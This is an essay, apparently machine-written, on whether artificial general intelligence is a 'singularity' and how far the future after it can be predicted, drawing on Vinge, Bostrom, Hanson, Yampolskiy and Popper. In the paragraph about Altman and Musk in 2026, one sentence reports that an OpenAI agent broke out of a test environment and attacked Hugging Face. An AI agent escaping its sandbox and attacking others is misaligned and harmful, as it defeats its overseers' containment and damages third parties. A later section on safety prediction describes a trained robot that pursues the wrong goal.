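# Is artificial general intelligence a singularity? Whether the future after it can be predicted

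## What it means to call AGI a singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that humans can, about as well as they can. Writers on AI have long called its arrival, or the arrival of even more capable AI, a "technological singularity", and some mean by this that nobody can usefully predict what comes afterwards. Others think that forecasters can say a good deal about it. The disagreement is partly factual and partly the result of people using the same words for different things.

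Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, so a system can meet one definition without meeting the other. If a government kept AGI out of most workplaces, AGI could exist without changing society much. A narrower system that only designed cheap reactors and new drugs might transform society and still be unable to run a small shop.

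A superintelligence is a system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* quotes his definition of it as a system that "exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Bostrom gives a similar definition elsewhere and, as Wilks (2019) points out, concedes that it is vague. The vagueness matters because a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice would make the future much harder to predict than one that slightly outperforms the best chemist at chemistry.

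Most arguments that the future cannot be predicted are about superintelligence. They apply to AGI only if AGI would lead to superintelligence fairly soon, which is itself a prediction that could be wrong.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied the idea to human affairs in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples of "singular points", including a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire. In such cases, an influence too small to notice determines the outcome, and Maxwell concluded that prediction becomes impossible.

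In his obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and colleague about the acceleration of technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. Both men would have had the technical sense in mind. Close to an essential singularity, a function comes as near as you like to every possible value, so its values at neighbouring points can be wildly different. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence, or explicitly discuss forecasting. He separately reported that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right, but that he wrongly feared another calamity almost immediately after it.

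The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising rate. More recently, Forethought, a research organisation, has distinguished three kinds of explosion: one that needs only better AI software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

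Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized this use of the word "singularity". The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, dates Vinge's first talks on the subject to the 1980s and his first article to 1993. In that article Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He added to Good's account the claim that people living before the event cannot see past it. Slides for a talk by Vinge (2005) explain the choice of word with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules profoundly change, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

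In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term and complains that people often assume a literal mathematical singularity and then ignore the whole idea as unphysical. Some growth models do contain a mathematical singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose the stock of knowledge, *X*, grows at the rate *gX*^φ, where φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. Start with *X* = 1 and *g* = 0.02 a year. If φ = 1, growth is exponential, and *X* reaches about 2.7 after fifty years. If φ = 2, then *X* = 1/(1 − 0.02*t*), which reaches 2 after twenty-five years, 10 after forty-five, and infinity in year fifty.

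Readers need not believe the last figure. Sandberg thinks a model of this kind can fit current or near-future growth well and then stop applying because of factors outside the model. The example also shows that explosive growth can be predictable, although the word "singularity" suggests both explosive growth and unpredictability. The curve with φ = 2 grows explosively, yet anyone who knows the formula can predict it exactly up to year fifty.

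### Three schools and three claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools. For each he gave a fairly modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating change school, best known through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything human brains have produced. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the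 intelligence explosion school, whose core claim is Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, so superintelligence arrives quickly.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI. They would contradict the strong event horizon claim by predicting anything at all, and the strong explosion claim by assuming that progress will keep its old pace. So two people can both say the singularity is coming even if one gives a dated forecast and the other believes no such forecast is possible.

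The event horizon school is the one mainly concerned with prediction. It claims that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable in a way that differs in kind from ordinary uncertainty. The name comes from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. According to the entry on the thesis in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, however, some predictions about that future are still possible.

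Bostrom divided the subject differently in 1998, in a way that is more useful here. Hanson had invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's idea, and Bostrom was one of the thirteen who did. He distinguished three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technical progress becomes extremely fast, *Superintelligence* that intelligence greater than human comes into existence, and *Unpredictability* that beyond some point we can foresee nothing, or almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom wanted to know which were part of the definition. If progress becomes extremely fast and superintelligence arrives, but people turn out to have foreseen a fair amount of what followed, was there no singularity, or was there one that Vinge was wrong about? Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had included Unpredictability in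 the definition, because it stopped them from thinking further.

None of the three claims follows from the others. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*. Machines eventually pass the human level, which gives Superintelligence without acceleration. Conversely, Bostrom thought that machines able to assemble almost anything molecule by molecule would make progress very fast by today's standards, even without a superintelligence.

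The most important case is one in which Verticality and Superintelligence hold but Unpredictability fails. Imagine that a laboratory builds a superintelligence in 2040, that the next two years bring a century's worth of new technology, and that the system has no rivals and one permanent goal, to turn matter into as many park benches as possible. The example of the benches comes from Bostrom, who saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence with such a goal, except that it is hard to think why anyone would build it. An observer in 2039 who knew all this could not predict which tools the system would invent or in what order, but she could predict with some confidence that there would be many more benches. The example assumes that the observer knows the system's goal, and whether anyone could know that about a real system is very much in dispute. But it shows that Unpredictability needs a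 separate argument, because it does not follow from fast progress and great intelligence.

Bostrom took unpredictability to mean that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible to obtain, which is a stronger claim than that we have little of it now. Vinge (1998) took a softer position in *Singularity*, his reply to the commentators. He reduced his case to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge kept using the word, and turned his own criticism to timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to envision, whereas Vinge was suggesting that the same transformation might take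 a few years.

People still use these terms loosely. Sam Altman (2025), the head of the AI company OpenAI, published the essay *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog in June of that year. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." On the event horizon thesis, forecasting should be impossible past that point, yet Altman went on to forecast. Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?*, a sceptical newsletter piece, quotes his expectation that in the most important ways "the 2030s may not be wildly different", with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's idea expressed in Vinge's metaphor. That reading seems right, and it removes the contradiction.

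By July 2026, Altman had said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote much the same after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech, disagreed because the AI had not begun to set its own goals or sustain itself. His criterion does not quite match any of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity".

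### Kinds of predictability

"Predictable" needs as careful a definition as "singularity". Suppose a country of ten million voters will choose a president next year from four candidates. The ways in which the result might or might not be predictable also apply to much larger questions.

The result of a vote is hard to predict in practice if nobody has run a poll yet, but money, interviews and a few more months will help. Something is unpredictable in principle when no available evidence or method would let a forecaster do better than ignorance. If the constitution replaced the vote with a fair draw among four sealed envelopes, nothing would help the forecaster pick the winner, but the forecaster would still know the odds. *Still struggling with chance*, published in Plus, compares a similar case in physics with the weather. Small measurement errors spoil long weather forecasts, whereas no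 measurement can reveal when a particular atom of caesium-137 will decay. Quantum mechanics still gives a probability distribution for the moment of decay. Because the half-life of caesium-137 is about thirty years, anyone with a gram of it can say with great confidence how much will remain in 2056. Real randomness therefore doesn't by itself make something unpredictable in principle, and anyone who defends the event horizon thesis at full strength has to hold that we don't know even the odds.

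The caesium also shows the difference between fine prediction, of particular actions or events, and coarse prediction, of broad outcomes, totals or limits. Whether one particular postman will vote, and for whom, is a fine question. A random poll of a thousand people can't answer it, but can estimate each candidate's share of the vote to within about three percentage points. The physics blog Backreaction (2014) uses a similar example against the view that free will puts human behaviour beyond science: you may not feel like going to work tomorrow, but most people will go. Coarse questions are not always easier, however. If the two leading candidates are level, a forecaster may know their shares very well and still have no idea who will win, because the result depends on a few thousand people and perhaps on the rain. As with Maxwell's rock, a small difference decides the outcome. Vingean uncertainty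 is a special case of the gap between fine and coarse prediction, in which we are unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach.

A forecast can also be useful without being certain. Suppose a forecaster gives the four candidates chances of 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent. A person who knows only the four names can do no better than 25 per cent each. The Brier score is one standard way to compare the two forecasts. It takes the difference between each candidate's stated probability and the outcome (1 for the winner, 0 for a loser), squares it, and adds up the four squares. Lower is better. The uniform guess scores 0.75 whoever wins. The forecaster scores about 0.31 if her favourite wins and about 1.31 if the outsider does, so in any single election she may look far worse than someone who knew nothing. But if she is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities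 match how often the events happen, her score will average about 0.6 over many such elections. This is a modest gain over ignorance, and most useful forecasting consists of gains of this kind.

The uniform guess is an imperfect benchmark because it depends on how one lists the possibilities. It gives the governing party's candidate a 25 per cent chance of winning if the options are the four candidates, but 50 per cent if the options are that she wins or loses. In an election, the ballot paper settles the list. No such list exists for the world after AGI, so anyone who claims to beat a uniform guess about it has to say what the options were.

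Predicting a world is different from understanding what it would be like to live in it. A voter may correctly predict that a candidate will win, leave a currency union and halve the army, without knowing what daily life will then be like. Someone who can vividly imagine life under each candidate may still be bad at guessing who will win. Bostrom applied the distinction to a universe that its rulers have arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. We could know that this was coming without grasping the experiences in it. He was willing to say that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would prevent us from usefully predicting much of what they did. Writers who call the future after AGI unimaginable may well be right, but it would not follow that the future is unpredictable.

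Predictability depends on the forecaster. A villager with a few rumours, a polling firm and a candidate's own campaign staff can all forecast the same election, but not equally far ahead. CORDIS's *(Un)predictability in physics* describes a physics model that defines unpredictability in terms of an agent, the information the agent can extract from its surroundings, and the limits on what it can know. A prediction horizon is how far ahead a given forecaster can beat a naive guess on a given kind of question, so it also varies between forecasters. People in 2026, with polls, models and history books, may be unable to say anything useful about the politics of 2100, while people in 2060 with far better forecasting machines might manage it easily.

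## The view that the future after AGI cannot be foreseen

Vinge argued for the event horizon thesis over some fifteen years, in an essay, several interviews and a long exchange with his critics. In the essay, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence was created. He thought this could happen in four ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might link themselves closely enough to machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He held that the future after any of these could not be predicted. Two years later he told *Wired* magazine, in a passage preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

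Vinge gave three arguments for this claim: that an author can't write a character smarter than the author, that we would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand us, and that our forecasting methods depend on humans running the world. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has since added a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

### The novelist's problem

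Vinge came to the subject as a writer of "hard" science fiction, the kind that tries to respect known science. Vinge reported that such writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led to superhuman minds within a few decades. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a posthuman age.

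The argument that the future after AGI cannot be foreseen compares forecasting to writing fiction. An author has to think of whatever a character does, and no author can think of what only a greater mind would think of, so no author can write a character smarter than herself. Forecasting a world run by superintelligences would mean writing a whole cast of such characters. Vinge designed a fictional universe around this problem. In parts of it, technical progress levels off after a few hundred years, which, he explained to his critics, gave him somewhere to play with the different possibilities.

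Authors can write characters cleverer than themselves, within limits. A novelist can spend a month on a deduction that her detective makes in a second, and she can choose the murderer first and lay the clues afterwards. But extra time only lets her imitate what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. He doubted, for example, that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach a single human insight even after the equivalent of a thousand years. If he was right, extra time won't let the novelist work out what a superintelligence would think.

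A better reply is that a novelist needs far more detail than a forecaster. A writer who knows no surgery can't describe how a brilliant surgeon repairs a heart, but she can predict that the patient will probably live. Damien Sullivan took the point further in a discussion on a futurist mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He wrote that if human beings dissolved into a soup of freely combining thinking abilities, a science-fiction writer might have no more stories to tell, while an economist saw only a modest increase in gross national product. The difficulty that science-fiction writers had in imagining the future is good evidence that detailed predictions will fail, but poor evidence about predictions of totals and averages, because a novel needs more detail than those provide.

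### Goldfish and people

Vinge's favourite argument compared us with animals. He told Reason magazine that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, includes an interview in which he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. The argument assumes that a goldfish can't understand human affairs however long it watches them, and that strongly superhuman minds would be about as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a goldfish's. Vinge concluded that we can't understand such minds, and therefore can't foresee a world they control.

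Hal Finney accepted the comparison for the sake of argument, with insects in place of goldfish, and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but its instincts contain a rough model of the world in which large animals are dangerous, so it flies away from us, and some people do want to catch it. Similar models have helped lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive alongside humans. Finney thought we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. But the insects' models came from many generations of living near large animals, and these models fail when people do something new. A cockroach's instincts make it run from a descending shoe but don't prepare it for poison that tastes like food. Forecasters in 2026 lack even the insects' experience, because they have never met a posthuman.

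Hanson rejected the comparison, denying that minds form a single ranking in which those at each level cannot understand those above. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and restricted ones, which can express only a few. Goldfish are restricted systems. They fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, and they couldn't understand a pocket calculator either. People are general systems, as any superintelligence would be. Hanson added that groups already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member to hold in memory. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message he wrote in July 1998, cites a complaint by older researchers in the sciences of mind that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This suggests that researchers have already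 found many of the important concepts. Anyone who believes in incomprehensible minds has to say instead that researchers keep repeating themselves because they cannot grasp the really important concepts.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a mind able to create explanations can in principle understand anything that any other mind can explain. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but people can use tools to increase their own. On this view, no mind could be beyond our understanding in the way ours is beyond a goldfish's.

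Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. His side can still answer that something people can understand "in principle" may take them too long to understand in practice. Suppose that a superintelligence's plan rests on an explanation a billion pages long. Someone who read a page a minute without sleeping would need about 1,900 years to finish it. A million people could read a thousand pages each in less than a day, but they would then have to combine what they had learned, and the system might carry out its plan before they finished.

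Understanding an idea that someone explains is also much easier than thinking of it first. Isaac Newton could surely have learned quantum mechanics from a teacher, but he could not have predicted the transistor. Deutsch would agree because, like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. If Deutsch is right that people can understand new knowledge but cannot predict it, they could learn very well from a superintelligence and still be bad at forecasting it.

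Hanson and Deutsch seem right to me about comprehension, or at least nobody has given a good reason to think that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to us in the way ours are to goldfish.

Vinge himself moved some way towards them. He came to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being, with an enormous unconscious part beneath it. Such a mind would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Still, there may be too much to learn, and people may only get to learn it afterwards.

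### The replication argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can do that is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

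By unpredictability he means that we cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof therefore excludes an unaided human being who reliably predicts the exact decisions. Reliability matters because some decisions are easy to predict. In noughts and crosses, a seven-year-old with two in a row knows exactly where a superintelligence will play next, if its goal is to avoid losing and it can't win at once. This doesn't make the child a superintelligence, because she would have to predict all the system's decisions, including the hard ones.

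Predicting an agent's decisions may not require being as smart as the agent, because people can predict a decision without reasoning their way to it. A secretary who keeps her employer's diary can predict his meetings for the next month without sharing his business judgement. Similarly, an engineer might predict an AI's decision by running a copy of the AI on the same problem. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the engineer then needs the copy's help to make the prediction. But his result would then apply only to people without such help, and the people who build a superintelligence may well have it.

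Yampolskiy grants that statistical analysis can do better than chance, and that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps, as the makers of chess programs do. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. The only way to find out exactly what some of these grids will do is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a less detailed description of the same grid could be predictable.

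The proof holds even when the gap in intelligence is small. A mediocre lawyer can't foresee every move a better one will make, since otherwise she would be just as good, but she can still give her client sensible odds on the verdict. The event horizon thesis requires our situation to differ in kind from hers. Yet Yampolskiy's own rule of thumb is that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence, so predictability would decline gradually, with no threshold beyond which it disappears.

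A better argument appears in a passage he quotes from Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory. Its contributors call an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by using options that we didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand if we saw them in advance. They note that people of the tenth century could not have listed the options open to people of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. If we can't list a system's options, we can't easily rule out outcomes, so broad predictions become difficult as well as detailed ones. How difficult they become depends on how well we know the field. The contributors think we know chemistry well enough to be sure that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but that human psychology is full of unexplored possibilities.

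### The loss of models

Vinge also described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded". This worry applies even if we could understand superhuman minds, as long as they are different from ours and in charge. People forecast human affairs from regularities, such as how many children families have, how shoppers respond to higher prices, or how voters punish a government in a recession. These regularities hold because the people acting have human lifespans, appetites and speeds of thought. After superintelligence, other minds would make most of the decisions that matter, so the regularities would fail, and so would forecasts based on them.

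A pension fund can estimate its payments thirty years ahead because people retire and die at fairly steady rates. Vinge expected a world in which pieces of a self could be copied and merged. If the fund's members could do that, its actuaries would have no table of such rates to use, and they might disagree about how many members the fund had.

The speed of change makes this problem worse. Vinge observed that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, so that developments once thought to be a million years away would probably come within a century. A forecaster whose model fails can normally collect new data and build another, but if the world changes faster than she can collect the data, each new model will be out of date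 too.

Hanson replied that Vinge had used our present concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be, so he evidently hadn't discarded all the old models and was getting useful results from them. Hanson also offered mathematical predictions of posthuman behaviour, which he said he had derived from first principles. On the mailing list, Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, enjoyed the paper but objected that it began from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about the structure and motives of the superintelligence. In another message in the thread, Hanson quoted a correspondent who was not sure that even Darwin's ideas would still hold.

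A forecaster whose model no longer applies may still be able to make some predictions. Suppose that cats reach an island that has never had a predator. An ecologist can no longer use her old records of the island's birds to predict how many there will be next year, and she can't say which nests the cats will rob first. She can still predict that the birds that nest on the ground will do badly, because she has seen what cats do elsewhere. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a forecaster who wants to make the same reply about one needs some other source of knowledge about how it will behave, such as having built it. Clemmensen's objection therefore has some force, and this argument is stronger than Vinge's other two.

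### Whether anyone could know that an AI is safe

The people who build a superintelligence need to be able to predict at least that it will not do terrible harm. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, that even this may be impossible. They define the prediction problem as how to tell beforehand whether running a given AI will lead to an outcome in a target set, such as all outcomes in which humanity survives. They consider this problem more fundamental than the alignment problem, how to build AI systems whose values match ours, because we can't know that a system shares our values without knowing what it will tend to do.

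Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we can't get around the problem by predicting the system's behaviour from its goals, because the goals are no easier to find out. On some theories of mind, an agent's goals are just a summary of how it behaves, so we would have to know the behaviour before we could know the goals. If a system instead acquires its goals in training, we can't be sure which goals it has acquired. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers think it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it may have learned to prefer red ground. If so, it would cover everything in red once it was outside with access to paint. They agree that the problem would be solved if engineers wrote goals directly into the system, but they regard this as a fantasy for the kinds of AI that look most promising.

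Others had already tried to prove something similar from the halting problem, the result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues imagined an AI that runs another program and starts to hurt people if that program stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given AI was safe would have to solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a procedure that can tell whether any given program behaves like a calculator, yet people make reliable calculators. A safety test only has to work for the AI you want to run, not for every possible AI.

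Their own argument is about particular systems. An intelligent agent deliberates, and they assume that no agent can know with certainty what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. Suppose someone has a test, simpler than the agent, that predicts with certainty whether the agent's decisions will lead outside the target set. A sufficiently intelligent agent could run the test on itself. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption, so no such test can exist.

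The argument depends almost entirely on the word "certainty", as the two writers recognise. To rule out a test that gives only high probabilities, they would have to assume that agents can't predict their own decisions even with high probability. This is false of people, who can be fairly confident, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The writers accept that their argument counts against provably safe AI but not against probabilistic predictions.

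They suspect that probabilistic predictions will also face a problem because, under a theorem published in 1970, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If controlling a superintelligence required a full model of it, the model would be about as complex as the original and perhaps as dangerous. But the theorem is about regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, and people often manage with much cruder ones, such as a thermostat that keeps a house comfortable without modelling the people who open its windows.

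Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us behind an "epistemic event horizon". They decline to put any probability on an AI catastrophe, although they think their argument gives reason to consider one more likely. Their argument doesn't justify going this far, because it shows at most that nobody can be certain and leaves open whether anybody can give odds. They argue more convincingly that if a mistake could kill everyone, the burden of proof should be on the builders to show that their predictions fall within a known margin of error. They know of no reliable method for doing this with systems likely to be generally intelligent.

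### Vinge's own speculations

Vinge often speculated about the future he called unknowable. In 1993 he thought that superhuman minds would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows, and that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones. He told Wired that everything beyond the singularity was completely unknowable, but in the same interview he said that if you became a billion times bigger than you are now, the new creature would resemble you about as much as you resemble your zygote. In September 1998 he ranked several scenarios by likelihood, putting a very fast transition through finely distributed computing first and a future with no singularity, because software had become too complex to manage, second. He told Finney and colleagues that he liked to speculate, usually after acknowledging that he "shouldn't have any business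 doing so".

Hanson already doubted that Vinge meant "unknowable" literally, and by the end of the discussion he had decided that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhumans. However, much of Vinge's speculation is compatible with the thesis that the future after the transition cannot be foreseen. His 1998 ranking is mainly about how the transition might happen, which the thesis does not cover. He also offered many of his pictures of what follows as scenarios, which he admitted were inconsistent with one another but valued because they suggested symptoms to watch for. A person can list ways that things might go without claiming to know their odds. But Vinge made a coarse prediction when he wrote that variable bandwidth would "likely" be a central feature of superhuman minds, and that is inconsistent with holding that nothing about them could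 be known.

He could consistently do it while holding what he called the "mild form" of his claim, that progress would be less knowable than in the past, but he never settled for that form. In a later interview with Blaschke he described the world after the singularity as "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and in 2008 he told Orban that he probably favored the event horizon view more strongly than most people.

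In 2008 Vinge also allowed that the question might be moot if people become smarter along the way. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to keep pace with the rise in intelligence himself, and that the transition would look smooth to anyone who did. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see the singularity as more like a horizon, but he doubted whether it would still be the same person. A child grows from an embryo, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has seen a bit further. Either way, Moravec's prospect doesn't help anyone who has to make a forecast before the transition begins.

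The replies leave a much weaker thesis than Vinge's. Once systems far more capable than people make most of the important decisions, people without comparable abilities or help will often be unable to predict particular actions or list all the means open to those systems. Many of the regularities people now use to make predictions will also fail, perhaps faster than anyone can replace them, so the prediction horizon will shrink for any question that depends on them. This failure is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind from ordinary uncertainty, because human beings have so far stayed in charge of what happened after wars and inventions. The full event horizon thesis also requires that nobody can give odds on anything and that every question about the future depends on how human beings behave, and neither claim follows from the weaker thesis.

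## The view that human affairs were never predictable

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, objected in a 2011 blog post that if the future after AGI counts as a singularity because nobody can foresee it, much of ordinary life may count as one too. By Vinge's definition, he wrote, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. Since futurists already have a bad record of prediction, he asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

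When a reader replied that we at least have a general idea of what the world will be like, Szabo doubted it. He asked how many people in the early 1950s had envisioned life after the sexual revolution, and how many in the 1440s had envisioned a society where most people could read. He called such changes "unpredictably unpredictable", because people didn't even know there was something they would fail to foresee. Yet nobody calls the spread of literacy a singularity. Szabo expected computers to take over mental work just as gradually, as they had been doing since the first adding machines, without suddenly making masses of people obsolete.

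Part of his case was a forecast that specialised programs would easily beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. That looks much less likely in 2026, when a single general-purpose model does work that used to need many separate programs. But his point about prediction doesn't depend on that forecast. Philosophers and social scientists had argued for decades that human affairs are hard to predict, for reasons that have little to do with AI. If they were right, AGI might make the future less predictable without making it unpredictable in a new way.

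### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this sort in *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social science can discover laws of historical development and use them to prophesy what comes next, as he took Karl Marx to have done. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, recounts that Popper had his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface of 1957 he claimed to have refuted it:

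1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Someone predicting in 1900 how many people the world could feed in 2000 would have needed to know about cheap artificial fertiliser, but Fritz Haber didn't show how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air until 1909.

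Popper defended the second premise by saying that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. To predict what a discovery will be, you would have to state it, and then you would already have made it. He also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he extended this argument to societies of predictors. If he was right, a civilisation of superintelligences couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

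But you can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. The chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and correctly predicted several properties of the missing elements. People can also give odds on future advances. One reply to Popper's followers is to offer them a hundred-to-one bet on whether a commercially viable fusion plant will be running by 2030, and let them choose the side. Almost everyone prefers one side, but someone who knew nothing about the growth of knowledge would have no reason to.

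Such odds can be badly wrong. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was about to give up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to do it. The person who knew most about the problem had misjudged how close he was to solving it. This doesn't show that nobody can estimate how far away a discovery is, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally be very surprised.

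Popper thought some social predictions were still possible. He allowed that an economist can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and said that his argument excluded historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences what happens. An article in Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx was describing tendencies that aren't inevitable. Popper's proof doesn't exclude forecasts of such tendencies either.

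Popper's argument therefore rules out more predictions the more new knowledge arrives. A forecaster can say a good deal about a decade in which scientists discover little, but much less about one that brings a century's worth of discoveries. The argument supports Szabo, because it gives the same reason for unpredictability before and after AGI. But it also supports Vinge's milder claim that the future would become less knowable.

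### MacIntyre's four sources

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued against managers and officials who claimed authority because they could supposedly predict how people would behave. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces MacIntyre's long critique of the social sciences to an anti-elitist humanism that he acquired in the British New Left. MacIntyre gave four reasons for thinking that managers and officials couldn't make such predictions, Popper's argument and three more.

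Following Popper, MacIntyre argued that human affairs are unpredictable partly because people invent new concepts. He imagined two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. The other asks what a wheel is. The first answers by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so has already invented it.

People also can't predict their own decisions before making them, so everyone's predictions of the future are incomplete. If you are still wondering whether to change jobs, you can only find out what you will choose by deciding. Your sister may be able to predict what you will do, but she can't predict the choices she hasn't made yet, or how they will affect you.

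His third reason is that social life resembles a game in which each player tries to predict the others while remaining hard to predict. Game theorists usually assume that the players and the rules are known. But in real life, several games go on at once, and the players may disagree about which one they are playing. A minister negotiating a treaty may also be trying to replace the prime minister, and her foreign counterpart may not learn this until the talks fail.

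Finally, there is plain accident. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill, and Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo.

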